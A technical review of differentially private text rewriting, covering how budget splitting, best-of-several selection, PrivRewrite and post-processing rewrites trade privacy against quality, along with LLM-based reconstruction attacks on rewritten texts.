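Averaging noisy numbers works because they scatter around the true value and their errors cancel. Sentences can't be averaged this way. A reader can look for words or ideas that recur across the rewrites, but this helps only if they recur because of the original text.

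An example from Li and colleagues shows how this can fail. The original is a customer's remark about getting something to work "After many tries" and hoping for a fix "for next time". At ε = 1,000, two of three runs with different random seeds produced "If you live in Northern California, it's a good time to try and", and the third produced the same text with Grenfell Tower in place of Northern California. A vote among the three would choose the California sentence. Apart from "time" and "try", which faintly echo the original, the runs agree because this is text the model tends to generate. At ε = 2,500 the three outputs had little in common, so greater agreement between rewrites did not indicate a larger budget.

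In DP-BART, splitting the budget reduces quality because of the decoder. The system adds normally distributed noise to a vector, then decodes it into text. If the owner published ten noisy vectors, each with a tenth of the total ρ, a recipient could average them, decode the result once and get a text as good as a single rewrite at the full budget. But the owner publishes only texts, and decoding each very noisy vector into a sentence destroys most of the faint signal that averaging needs.

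Token-by-token systems fail in a different way. Arnold (2025), in *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text*, argues that an unnatural word choice early in a sentence affects the words that follow, because the model has to continue from it. At ε = 100, DP-Prompt rewrote a sentence about a man named Amrozi accusing his brother of distorting evidence as one about a witness whose pregnant wife had left him. A second run would probably drift to a different topic, so words at the same position in the two rewrites would be unrelated.

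DP-MLM replaces the words of the original in place, so its rewrites do line up. In its version of the same sentence, a man alleges that his nephew was "distracting his testimony". A reader with several such versions could pick the most common word at each position, which is the closest text comes to the yes/no case.

### Splitting raises the temperature

For systems that sample from clipped scores, the privacy budget of one rewrite is inversely proportional to the temperature. Under basic composition, the owner must therefore multiply the temperature by k to make k rewrites within the budget of one. This replaces the odds between any two tokens with their k-th root. If one token is a million times as likely as another in a single rewrite, it is a thousand times as likely in each of two rewrites and only about four times as likely in each of ten.

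The earlier example of choosing among a thousand words, where the right word scores 1 and the other 999 score 0, shows how steep the loss can be. Every row uses a total budget of 20 for this choice.

| Rewrites | ε for the choice in each | Chance that a given rewrite has the right word | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
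| 10 | 2 | 0.27% | 2.7% |

The last column makes the split look better than it is, since a reader doesn't know which rewrite to believe. With two rewrites aligned word by word, the reader takes the word where they agree and has no reason to prefer either where they differ. If each has the right word with probability p, the reader's guess is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p. The second rewrite therefore doesn't make the guess more accurate overall, although the reader can trust the guess more when the two rewrites agree.

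The drop is so sudden because the right word has to outweigh all the others combined. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so the drop occurs at a higher budget. An owner whose budget per token is far above that level can split it without visible harm. At 1,000 per token, DP-Prompt copied its input almost word for word, and it would very likely do much the same at 500. But a document budget that adds up such numbers gives no meaningful formal protection. Splitting starts to harm the text at roughly the point where a smaller budget would start to make the guarantee more meaningful.

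Accounting in ρ makes the rule less strict for small budgets. The exponential mechanism uses ρ = ε²/8 per token, so four rewrites can share one rewrite's ρ if each token gets half the ε, which only requires doubling the temperature. Thirty tokens at ε = 1 and four rewrites of thirty tokens at ε = 0.5 both use ρ = 3.75, though both settings produce gibberish.

### What a smaller share does to the text

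In 2023, Igamberdiev and Habernal published DP-BART rewrites of a voice assistant request, "i want to hear something eclectic", at several privacy budgets. Each F1 score in the table is for a classifier trained to sort such requests into seven types, using one rewrite of each request made at the budget shown.

| ε per rewrite | Rewrites within a total of 2,500 | The sample begins | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
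| 2,500 | 1 | "The following is a list of interesting things to hear from the eclectic" | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 2 | "i want to hear something different from what everyone else has been hearing" | 0.80 |
| 500 | 5 | "i want to hear something like this. If you want to listen to music" | 0.65 |
| 250 | 10 | "In the last three year in the last time it seems to" | 0.60 |

Only the rewrite with the largest budget keeps "eclectic". The middle two keep the opening words but lose what the person asked for, and the one with the smallest budget, 250, keeps nothing a reader could recognise. If the other nine rewrites at 250 are like this one, voting among them can't recover the request. The classifier still reaches an F1 of 0.60 on such texts because it learns from thousands of them, and faint traces of each kind of request add up. Traces might also add up across many rewrites of one request, but the experiment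 made only one rewrite per text at each budget.

On the two million Amazon reviews, the F1 falls only from 0.87 at ε = 2,500 to 0.82 at ε = 250. Splitting the budget would therefore lower each rewrite's F1 only slightly, but an owner who accepts 0.82 can make a single rewrite at ε = 250 and leave the other nine tenths of the budget unused.

If the budget is tracked in ρ, ten DP-BART rewrites with a total ε of 2,500 could have about 320 each instead of 250. The standard deviation of the noise in each would still be √10, or about 3.2, times as large as in a single rewrite that used the whole budget. It would rise from about 1.8 to 5.8 times the largest value a clipped number can have.

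A better decoder can reduce the damage done by giving each rewrite a small share of the budget. In *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*, Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues (2026) asked 294 people to choose the most acceptable of three private versions of a text, all made by one system at the same budget. They then retrained DP-BART's decoder to favour the kind of version people chose. The retraining uses no privacy budget, because the decoder runs after the noise is added and the training texts were public. Over three datasets, it improved the similarity between rewrite and original by 1.11 standard deviations at ε = 250 and by 0.07 at ε = 1,500.

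Rewrites still become much less similar to the original when each gets a small share of the budget. On Trustpilot reviews, the best retrained models reached a similarity of 0.72 at ε = 1,500, 0.66 at 750 and 0.42 at 250. An owner with a total budget of 1,500 could therefore make two rewrites that are each nearly as close to the original as a single one would be, but six would each be much further away. Rewrites that are close to the original can also be hard to read. Many participants said they were picking the least bad option, and a recurring complaint was that they could not follow the texts at all.

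A small budget destroys style, among other things, and in some systems a large budget does not restore it. In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) rewrote 9,691 English web documents, from personal blogs to technical reports, at budgets from 10 to 250 per token. The study used DP-MLM and DP-Paraphrase, the earlier token-by-token system of Mattern and colleagues. It counted 67 grammatical features, such as pronouns, questions and types of subordinate clause. It then used Burrows' Delta, a distance between word or feature frequencies that scholars use to attribute texts to authors, to measure how far each rewrite had moved from its original.

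Texts rewritten by both systems lost personal pronouns, direct questions and adverbs of time and place. DP-Paraphrase used connectives such as "since" and "whereas" up to two and a half times as often as the human writers, but used "because" and "although" less often. Personal, persuasive writing came out as neutral reporting. The shift towards impersonal prose was about half as large with DP-MLM, and its style moved back towards the original as the budget grew. DP-Paraphrase's style stopped getting closer to the original beyond a certain budget, which Arnold attributes to the collection of paraphrases it was trained on.

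Combining rewrites cannot remove these errors because they are systematic. Averaging cancels errors that differ between rewrites, but if all ten rewrites drop the question mark and the "I", what they have in common will lack them too. A writer who wants to stay anonymous may welcome this loss, though the study did not test whether it prevents an attacker from identifying authors.

The results also suggest that splitting the budget could hurt DP-MLM more than DP-Paraphrase, at least in style. If a system stops improving above a certain budget, splitting does no harm as long as each share stays at or above that level. At the smallest budgets, the distance did not fall steadily as ε grew, so a small difference between two small shares may not be visible in the text.

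### DP-GTR, which combines ten rewrites into one

DP-GTR is the clearest published attempt to build one text out of several private ones. In its experiments, a language model paraphrases each prompt, which is a question, ten times by temperature sampling. A program drops common words such as "the" and keeps the ten most frequent remaining words across the paraphrases as keywords. It also picks the paraphrase with the lowest perplexity as the example for the final question.

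A language model is then instructed to write a new question like the example but without the ten keywords that won the vote. It runs at a temperature of 0 or close to it, because its input is already differentially private and needs no further noise.

A second variant, DP-GTR-JEM, picks the keywords with a version of the exponential mechanism, which uses more of the privacy budget. The added noise gives no extra privacy, because the words are counted in paraphrases that are already private, and plain counting is post-processing that uses no budget. This variant also did worse in the tests.

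Li, Fan and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions each from PFL-DocVQA, which has open-answer questions about scanned documents, and Commonsense QA, which has questions with five options. They measured leakage as the overlap between the final question and the original, and usefulness as the quality of GPT-3.5's answers to the final question. In one experiment GPT-3.5 also wrote the paraphrases, at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. The results below are on scales from 0 to 100, where ROUGE-1 measures shared words and BLEU measures shared word sequences.

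| Collection | Method | ROUGE-1 with the original question | BLEU with the original question | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFL-DocVQA | DP-Prompt | 56.91 | 23.24 | 45.87 |
| PFL-DocVQA | DP-GTR | 43.94 | 13.40 | 43.18 |
| PFL-DocVQA | DP-GTR-JEM | 47.28 | 20.98 | 43.07 |
| Commonsense QA | DP-Prompt | 49.73 | 19.18 | 62.65 |
| Commonsense QA | DP-GTR | 30.01 | 4.61 | 54.10 |
| Commonsense QA | DP-GTR-JEM | 35.11 | 8.33 | 53.60 |

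On Commonsense QA, the system lowers overlap from 49.73 to 30.01 and loses 8.55 points of accuracy. On the document questions, it lowers overlap from 56.91 to 43.94 and loses 2.69 points. The article's running text mistakenly gives the document questions' overlap figures for Commonsense QA. DP-Prompt's overlap varied widely, with standard deviations of 18.0 and 13.5, so the drop in overlap on the document questions is smaller than one standard deviation.

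Measuring word overlap also favors this design. The final instruction forbids the words that recur most, which are often words from the original, so the overlap falls almost automatically. A question can still reveal its subject without using any telling words. A stricter test would be to have an attacker try to guess the subject from the final question.

The formal cost is easiest to see for Llama-3.1-8B, the open model in the other experiments, because its scores can be clipped. At a temperature of 1 the article gives a budget of 19.4 per token. One 30-token paraphrase then costs 582, and ten cost

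$$10\times 30\times 19.4=5{,}820.$$

That is also the budget of the final question. With GPT-3.5 there is no such figure, because nobody outside OpenAI can clip its scores.

The comparison with DP-Prompt uses the same temperature for both methods, which gives DP-GTR ten times the total privacy budget. To match that total, DP-Prompt would have to run at a temperature of 0.1, where the article lists a budget of 194 per token and one paraphrase uses 5,820. At that temperature the model nearly always picks its most likely token, so the paraphrase would probably be fluent, close to the original and easy to answer. This would make the baseline more useful but increase its overlap with the original.

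One could also limit DP-GTR to a total budget of 582, the amount a single paraphrase uses at a temperature of 1. Each of its ten paraphrases would then need a temperature of 10, which uses 1.94 of the budget per token. The highest-scoring token would be at most 2.6 times as likely as the lowest-scoring one, so the ten paraphrases would be nearly random and share hardly any words for the program to count.

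The experiments always use ten paraphrases. A fair test would fix the total privacy budget per question, run the whole procedure with one, two, five and ten paraphrases, and set the temperature each time by the rule above. The single-paraphrase run matters most because it would show how much of the benefit comes from the final instruction and how much from having several paraphrases.

No published study of text rewriting seems to vary the number of rewrites while keeping the total privacy budget fixed. The closest is *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, which divided a document's budget among its sentences and found that DP-BART's output collapsed. But that study used each share on a different sentence, so a recipient never had two versions of the same sentence to compare.

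### Unequal shares

The GPT-3.5 experiment gave the ten paraphrases different temperatures, which divides the budget unequally. The article lists temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, which makes eleven values for ten paraphrases. With the ten lowest temperatures and Llama's clipping range, the total budget for ten 30-token paraphrases would be about 6,800. The paraphrase with the lowest temperature would use 17% of it and the one with the highest 6%. Since a low-temperature paraphrase is usually the most fluent, the final question would tend to be based on it, while the higher-temperature ones would mainly contribute to the word count.

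For yes/no answers, an unequal split can be better than an equal one but is still worse than no split. If the reviewer divides the total of 3 into answers at 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the two weak answers together carry less weight than the strong one. The observer should therefore always follow the strong answer and will be right 88.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for three equal answers. The weak answers use 1 of the total budget without improving the observer's accuracy.

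Survey designers reached the same conclusion for questions on different subjects. *Marginal Release Under Local Differential Privacy* (2017) describes the choice between answering m questions at ε/m each and using randomised response with sampling. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) proves for three common local mechanisms that results are more accurate when each person answers one randomly chosen question with the whole budget than when they split it. It adds that this may be unfair to some people. For example, someone who draws a question about HIV status at ε = ln 7 (about 2) reports the truth with a probability of 87%. A company that wants a summary and a paraphrase from thousands of customers could likewise ask each customer for only one.

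An owner who doesn't know how much budget a usable text needs can start with a low ε and double it. With DP-BART, that might mean rewrites at ε = 250, 500 and 1,000, for a total of 1,750, which is less than twice the largest. Andersson and colleagues describe this "ε-doubling" as the standard way to serve recipients with different levels of trust. As with any adaptive series, the owner has to base each decision to continue only on the private rewrites, and the guarantee has to cover the whole planned series.

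The extra privacy loss from doubling comes from drawing independent randomness each time, and the owner can avoid it for some mechanisms. *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (2015) shows how to publish a noisy number and later a more accurate one so that releasing both uses no more privacy budget than releasing the second alone. *Randomized Response with Gradual Release of Privacy Budget* (2024) applies the idea to yes/no answers.

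For example, suppose the reviewer has answered at ε = 1 and later wants to answer again at ε = 3. The reviewer should make the second answer true with probability 98.4% if the first was true, and 86.7% if the first was false. Overall, the second answer is true 95.3% of the time, as a single answer at ε = 3 would be. The first answer looks like a noisy copy of the second and reveals nothing more about the truth, so the total ε is 3 instead of 4.

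Andersson and colleagues extend this to releases in any order, for any type of noise where adding more to a smaller amount can produce a larger one. This includes Laplace noise and the normally distributed noise in DP-BART. An owner could keep the noisy vectors, coordinate the noise in each new vector with the noise in earlier ones, and decode each vector into a text. All the rewrites together would then use only as much of the privacy budget as the least noisy one, because decoding is post-processing. The method does not directly apply to token-by-token systems, which have no noisy vector to coordinate.

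## Releasing only the best of several rewrites

An owner who needs only one good text can make ten private rewrites, publish the best and delete the other nine. Under basic composition, the privacy losses of all ten still add up, even though recipients see only one. The owner can keep the total much lower by choosing the number of rewrites at random and ranking them by a differentially private score.

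### When the choice itself leaks

Choosing a candidate by comparing it with the original can leak a lot, even if the candidates themselves reveal nothing. Suppose the reviewer answers the Boilerjuice question ten times, flipping a fair coin each time. Each answer has ε = 0 because it doesn't depend on the truth. The reviewer then publishes a true answer if any of the ten is true. The published answer is false only if all ten are false, which has probability 1/1,024, so it is 1,023 times as likely to be true as false. The choice alone therefore has an ε of 6.9.

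An owner who reads ten rewrites and picks the one that makes the point best is also comparing them with the original, because they know what it said. No privacy budget accounts for this choice.

Choosing a rewrite by its fluency adds nothing to the total privacy budget. A program can measure fluency as each candidate's perplexity under a public language model without seeing the original, so the choice is post-processing. DP-GTR picks its example paraphrase this way. The owner still has to count the budgets of all the candidates.

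Some privacy guarantees cover only the choice among candidate texts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) describes a selector that scores a set of candidates for each private sample, adds Gaussian noise to the scores and picks the candidate with the highest noisy score. Its (ε, δ) guarantee applies to the noisy scores and the index of the selected candidate. The paper states that the guarantee does not cover how the candidates were generated, the selected text or the finished collection. Because a recipient sees the selected text, this ε does not limit what they can learn.

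### A random number of attempts

Making exactly ten attempts and publishing one can leak as much as publishing all ten. Suppose the reviewer now uses randomised response honestly, answering ten times at ε = 1, and publishes "yes" if any answer is "yes". This rule uses only the randomised answers, not the true one. But a published "no" means that all ten answers were "no", which happens 4.4% of the time for a non-customer and about twice in a million for a customer. The ratio of these probabilities is e¹⁰, the largest possible even if all ten answers were published. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, use this example to prove that no bound below kε holds for every mechanism when the number of attempts is a fixed k.

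Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, showed that a random number of attempts removes the problem. They were thinking of someone who trains a model privately with many different settings and keeps the best one, a task known as hyperparameter tuning. For a rewriting system, their algorithm is as follows:

1. Rewrite the original once and score the result.
2. Flip a biased coin that comes up heads with probability γ.
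3. On tails, go back to step 1. On heads, publish the highest-scoring rewrite so far and delete the rest.

The algorithm makes 1/γ attempts on average. If each attempt, including its score, is ε-differentially private, the published rewrite is 3ε-differentially private for any γ.

With γ = 0.1, the reviewer again makes ten attempts on average. A non-customer now publishes "no" 21.4% of the time and a customer 3.5% of the time. The ratio of 6.0 corresponds to an ε of 1.8 instead of 10. A "no" is weaker evidence than before because the reviewer may have made only one attempt.

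The proof is short. For a given rewrite z, let p be the probability that one attempt produces z, p₀ the probability that it produces something with a higher score, and p₁ = p₀ + p. Adding up over every possible number of attempts gives

$$\Pr[\text{publish }z]=\frac{\gamma\,p}{\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p_0\big)\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p_1\big)}.$$

Replacing the original text with a neighbouring one changes p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε each. The numerator and the two brackets therefore each change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the whole fraction changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

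Papernot and Steinke generalised the coin to a family of distributions with a parameter η above −1, and proved a cost of (2 + η)ε. The coin is the case η = 1. At η = 0 the number of attempts K follows the logarithmic distribution,

$$\Pr[K=k]=\frac{(1-\gamma)^k}{k\,\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

and the cost falls to 2ε. It falls further for negative η, but then the algorithm stops after one attempt too often to be of much use. Papernot and Steinke found that η = −0.5 did very poorly.

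Liu and Talwar also have a 2ε method for an owner who can set a quality threshold in advance. The owner keeps rewriting until a rewrite's score reaches the threshold, then publishes that rewrite. The probability of publishing a given passing rewrite is p, the probability that one attempt produces it, divided by the probability that an attempt passes the threshold. Each of these probabilities changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so their ratio changes by at most e^(2ε). If the threshold is too high, the process may never end, so a practical version also stops at random or after a maximum number of attempts, sometimes with nothing to publish.

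These theorems come with conditions that a text owner could easily break:

- A score that compares a rewrite with the original needs noise of its own. An attempt might spend 0.8 on the rewrite and 0.2 on a noisy similarity score, for an ε of 1.
- Nobody else may see the discarded rewrites or learn how many there were. A program that publishes as soon as it finishes may give away the number of attempts by how long it takes.
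- Each attempt may pick at random from a list of prompts or systems, but the owner has to fix the list beforehand. Papernot and Steinke note that their results do not directly cover someone who adjusts later attempts after seeing earlier ones. Basic composition does cover that.

### Compared with paying for ten rewrites

Suppose each rewrite has a document-level ε of 2 and a one-in-ten chance of being readable, and the fluency score ranks every readable text above every unreadable one. The third column of the table, calculated with a formula from Papernot and Steinke, shows the average share of single attempts that score lower than the published rewrite.

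| Procedure | Total ε | Outscores, on average | Chance that the published text is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Exactly ten attempts, publish the best | 20 | 91% | 65% |
| Coin, ten attempts on average | 6 | 83% | 53% |
| Coin, 100 attempts on average | 6 | 96% | 92% |
| Logarithmic, ten on average | 4 | 75% | 42% |
| Logarithmic, 100 on average | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Repeat until readable | 4 | 95% | 100% |

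Stopping by coin flip, with ten attempts on average, gives a slightly worse text than making exactly ten attempts but uses less than a third of the privacy budget. Raising the average to 100 takes more computing time but no more privacy budget. The logarithmic distribution does worse because it often stops early. With an average of ten attempts, it makes only one attempt 27% of the time, compared with 10% for the coin flip.

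The method in the last row is the best choice if a program can recognise a readable text. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving up after each failure and a limit of 3,000 attempts, the total privacy budget rises from 4 to 4.1, and the owner has a less than 1% chance of ending up with no rewrite.

Selection is harder to justify against a single rewrite that uses the whole privacy budget. An owner with a total budget of 6 could make one rewrite at ε = 6 or choose among rewrites at ε = 2. With the retrained DP-BART, for example, halving the budget from 1,500 slightly lowered similarity to the original. Choosing among rewrites made at the lower budget would have to make up for that loss, and a fluency score doesn't measure similarity. Selection therefore helps most when a system usually fails in ways that are visible in the text itself. If nearly every attempt is gibberish, as with DP-Prompt at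 small budgets, the best of a hundred will probably be gibberish too.

### Tighter accounting and its limits

Two papers from 2024 examined whether better analysis could lower the threefold privacy loss, which still looks high for showing one text. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, built a mechanism that almost reaches the bound. It has a good, a middling and a poor output. At ε = 1, the good output has probability 10% on one input and 27% on its neighbour, while the middling one has probability 0.27% and 0.1%. The coin procedure makes a thousand attempts on average. Publishing the middling output is evidence for the first input, both because that output is more likely there and because no attempt produced the good one, which is more likely on the neighbour. The true privacy loss is 2.96, against a bound of 3.

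A distribution with a lower privacy loss cannot help much either. Liu and Talwar showed that the privacy loss must increase by about a factor of two even in simple settings. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) likewise reports that the best methods can get arbitrarily close to 2ε, and that the lower bound indicates this is the limit under a reasonable notion of accuracy.

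Typical leakage can be much smaller than the theory allows. Xiang and colleagues attacked the tuning of image classifiers trained with noise. When a single training run had ε = 4, the general theory allowed an ε of up to 6.79 for the whole procedure. They measured leakage of only 1.91 to 2.13 with an attacker under realistic conditions, but 4.28 to 4.68 with an attacker who controlled both the training data and the scoring rule. The higher range exceeds the budget of one run, so counting only the winning run is not safe. An attack gives only a lower limit on leakage, and these results are for model training, not text rewriting.

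Koskela, Redberg and Wang (2024), in *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection*, improved the accounting for mechanisms with a δ. They use the whole curve that gives the δ needed for each ε. When tuning a noisily trained model, their bounds allow about three times as many candidates as earlier ones for the same privacy budget. They also let the number of attempts follow a binomial distribution, which varies less than the earlier choices and makes very short runs rarer. A simpler result of theirs is that if each attempt is (ε, δ)-private and the average number of attempts is m, the published one has a δ of mδ and an ε of about 3ε when a coin flip decides whether to stop, or 2ε when the number of attempts follows the logarithmic distribution.

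Applied to the earlier example of ten 30-token rewrites at ε = 1 per token, with an overall δ of one in a million, this gives:

| What the owner publishes | Total ε |
|---|---|
| All ten, by the plain sum | 300 |
| All ten, by adding up ρ | 83 |
| The best, with the coin and the 3ε theorem | 90 |
| The best, with the coin and the newer accounting | 58 |
| The best, with the logarithmic distribution and the newer accounting | 39 |

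The plain 3ε theorem is worse here than publishing everything and adding up ρ. For normally distributed noise at small budgets, the coin procedure may save nothing. Ten rewrites with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ each have a total ε of about 3.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whether the owner publishes all of them or uses the coin procedure. Koskela and colleagues mention a similar finding by Mohapatra and colleagues for moderate numbers of candidates. The coin procedure does better with more attempts. For a hundred rewrites, its total ε is about 3.2, compared with 10.7 for publishing everything.

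All these results assume that every attempt has the same budget. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) allows the budgets to differ. Its procedure uses only about twice the budget of the winning attempt, even if other attempts had larger budgets. If an owner raises the budget in steps of 100, stops at 500 and releases that last rewrite, the total is 1,500 under basic composition but about 1,000 under this method. The lower total is known only after the winner is chosen, so a guarantee stated in advance has to assume that the attempt with the largest budget wins. With budgets up to 1,000, that guarantee would be about 2,000.

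### PrivRewrite: one private version, fifty candidates

Another way to keep the total privacy budget from growing with the number of candidates is to read the original only twice. *PrivRewrite* (Kim, 2025) does this in two phases, with budgets ε₁ and ε₂.

In the first phase, the owner's computer garbles the text by replacing each token with a random choice from the exponential mechanism. A commercial language model then writes up to 50 candidate rewrites from the garbled version. Because the model never receives the original, its work is post-processing, and 50 candidates use the same privacy budget, ε₁, as one. A program then removes near-duplicates by comparing the candidates with one another, which uses no more of the budget.

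The second phase scores each remaining candidate from 0 to 1 by how close its averaged word vector is to the original's. The exponential mechanism then picks one candidate with budget ε₂, so the total budget is ε₁ + ε₂. The number of attempts doesn't have to be random here, because the exponential mechanism uses ε₂ only once, however long the list is.

Kim's main technical step is to bound the sensitivity of that score. Changing one token in a text of T tokens moves the average vector only slightly, so with the default settings the score changes by at most 1/T. For 100 tokens and ε₂ = 1, a candidate that scores 0.05 higher than another is then about 12 times as likely to be chosen. With the naive sensitivity of 1, it would be only 2.5% more likely.

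The tests used 500 question-and-answer pairs from MedQuAD, a collection of consumer health information, and 1,000 film reviews from IMDB. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the candidates, and the total ε ranged from 0.25 to 4. Kim measured how similar the published text was to the original with two language-model scores and compared PrivRewrite with three alternatives:

- publishing the garbled version itself
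- PrivRewrite with the naive sensitivity
- an older method that adds noise to word vectors under metric DP, whose ε means something different

PrivRewrite scored highest on both datasets and both measures, followed by the naive variant, the metric-DP method and the garbled text. The naive variant chooses a candidate almost at random, so much of the improvement over the garbled text must come from the language model's repairs. At ε = 2 on MedQuAD, the garbled versions had an average similarity of 0.736 to the originals, while the candidates averaged 0.806.

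On MedQuAD at ε = 2, similarity rose as the number of candidates grew from 10 to 50, and so did the running time. With 10 candidates, PrivRewrite already beat the garbled text and the metric-DP method. Kim also divided the total ε of 2 between the phases in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. An even split did best, moderately uneven splits did nearly as well, and the extremes did worse. A small ε₁ leaves the language model too little information, and a small ε₂ makes the choice too random to find the best candidate. All candidates come from a single garbled version, so choosing among them cannot reliably restore what that version lost.

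### What PrivRewrite's ε protects

Kim's ε of 0.25 to 4 is a token-level figure, meaning that neighbouring inputs are two texts of the same length that differ in one token. The guarantee is therefore not necessarily stronger than DP-BART's, even though DP-BART's ε is 250.

Group privacy converts the per-token guarantee into a document-level total. Changing one text into another that differs in d tokens takes d steps between neighbours, and each step can add ε, so the total is dε. For two 100-token texts that differ in every token, ε = 2 gives a total of 200, which allows the probability of an output to differ between them by a factor of up to e^200, a number with 87 digits. Even the smallest setting, ε = 0.25, gives a total of 25.

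A patient who wants to hide a diagnosis needs protection for more than the name of the illness. If a different diagnosis would also change the symptoms, the drug and the clinic, twelve tokens might differ. At ε = 2 per token, the bound is then e²⁴, or about 26 billion.

A guarantee with a δ fares worse, because each step also adds to δ and multiplies what has built up so far:

$$\delta_d=\delta\,\big(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(d-1)\varepsilon}\big).$$

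At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, δ_d first exceeds 1 at fifteen tokens, and the guarantee then no longer limits privacy loss. PrivRewrite avoids this because its δ is 0.

At document level, the refined sensitivity uses much more privacy budget than the naive sensitivity of 1, a difference the token-level ε does not reflect. With the naive sensitivity, the second phase is ε₂-private for any two documents, since no score can change by more than 1. For a 100-token text with ε₁ = ε₂ = 1, the naive variant's document-level total is therefore 101 instead of 200. For PrivRewrite, which uses the refined sensitivity, a direct calculation with 50 candidates lowers the total only to about 154.

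The published samples raise a more serious doubt. By the printed formula, no replacement word in the first phase can be more than e^(ε₁/2) times as likely as another. At the largest setting that is 2.7, so with a 30,000-word vocabulary an original word would survive about once in 11,000 times. Yet the garbled sample for a text about a rare skin tumour still contains the tumour's name, "Pilomatrixoma", along with "neck" and "usually not". Another sample begins "Autoimmune hepatitis is a chronicor", which repeats a typing error in the original. The program must have copied some words or drawn replacements from short lists of similar words. In either case, as with the words that DP-IPI copies, no finite ε applies.

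The similarity scores support the same conclusion, since the garbled versions' average on MedQuAD rises only from 0.708 to 0.746 as ε grows sixteenfold. If the name of a disease survives, a language model can also fill in much of an encyclopedia entry from general knowledge, which would not help it with a private letter.

Like other word-by-word replacement, the first phase keeps the number of tokens, so the guarantee covers only texts of equal length. The company that runs the language model sees the garbled version and can tell a 12-token note from a 200-token letter with certainty. Padding or cutting every text to one length would hide this difference, but padding adds useless words and cutting loses content.

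Randomly adding and deleting tokens is a weaker remedy, because the output's length still tends to follow the original's. *DP-MLM* tested it on Trustpilot reviews, with a 10% or 25% chance of adding a token and a 5% chance of deleting one. The rewrites became more useful, but attackers also did better, especially those who had trained on rewritten texts, so the overall trade-off between usefulness and privacy was worse than when the length was left unchanged.

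## Rewriting again without reading the original

PrivRewrite can produce fifty candidates with the same privacy budget as one because its language model works from a garbled copy and never sees the original. This is post-processing, and the same rule lets an owner rewrite a private rewrite, or send one stored version to every recipient, without using more of the budget. Linking the randomness of successive versions also keeps the added privacy loss small, though not zero. All these designs limit what the later versions can contain.

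### Rewriting the rewrite

*Just Rewrite It Again* describes a model trained to undo the damage of private rewriting. The owner of a text runs the rewriting system on 100,000 public web texts and trains a language model to recover each original from its private version. The model then rewrites the private version of the owner's own text, and the owner releases only the result. In a more advanced variant, the owner trains the model further on public texts of the same kind, such as other people's reviews.

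The experiments used DP-BART and DP-Prompt on Yelp reviews by ten authors and on Trustpilot reviews. Attackers tried to identify the author of a Yelp review or the gender of a Trustpilot reviewer. The table shows the results for DP-BART on Yelp. As before, the static attacker learned from original texts and the adaptive attacker from processed ones.

| ε | Released text | Static attacker's F1 | Adaptive attacker's F1 | Similarity to the original |
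|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | Private rewrite | 25.7 | 50.1 | 0.31 |
| 625 | Rewritten again | 19.0 | 26.3 | 0.31 |
| 625 | Rewritten again, with extra training on reviews | 25.2 | 33.6 | 0.42 |
| 1,875 | Private rewrite | 22.0 | 70.9 | 0.57 |
| 1,875 | Rewritten again | 27.1 | 39.3 | 0.50 |
| 1,875 | Rewritten again, with extra training on reviews | 40.3 | 48.1 | 0.53 |

Across both datasets and both systems, a second rewriting gave the lowest attack score in 13 of 16 comparisons. With DP-Prompt on Yelp there was little room for improvement, because the attackers already did hardly better than always guessing the most frequent author. An exception was the static attacker on DP-BART at ε = 1,875, whose F1 rose from 22.0 to 40.3. This is probably because the attacker was trained on ordinary reviews, and the extra training pushes the text back towards their style.

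Similarity can rise because the model has learned what reviews usually contain, even though it has learned nothing more about this particular review. For example, such a model could clean up DP-BART's garbled music request, but it could restore the lost word "eclectic" only by chance.

The model can also add plausible details that the original never had. *Just Rewrite It Again* mentions this risk to factual accuracy but does not measure it. Invented details may do little harm in a training set for a sentiment classifier, but they matter in a complaint or a medical note. The method is also laborious because each combination of rewriting system and budget needs its own model, so the experiments required twelve models.

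The exemption ends as soon as any later step uses the original. This happens, for example, if the owner checks the final text against the original and corrects the company's name, or includes their own letters in the model's training data.

### When the attacker does the second rewriting

A recipient can also run the second step. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* tests an attacker who knows the rewriting system and its budget and has three texts that resemble the target. The attacker privatises these three, puts each original and its private version into a prompt, and asks a language model to recover the original of the target text.

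The study covers four word-by-word systems and three collections: the Yelp reviews, 709 posts by 50 authors on a mental health forum, and 12,283 emails by 28 senders at the energy company Enron. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash reconstructed all three collections. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, reconstructed the posts and emails with broadly similar results.

The reconstructions read much better than the private texts. For Yelp reviews privatized at the smallest budget with SanText, which replaces words with similar ones, GPT-4o mini cut perplexity from 1,009 to 50 and raised similarity to the originals from 0.42 to 0.62.

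On the Enron emails, reconstruction by the two commercial models helped the static attacker in all 18 comparisons for three of the systems, but the adaptive attacker did worse after reconstruction in 16 of the 18. With 1-Diffractor at its largest budget, the static attacker's F1 rose from 13.8 to 32.7, close to the 38.0 it reached on the original emails.

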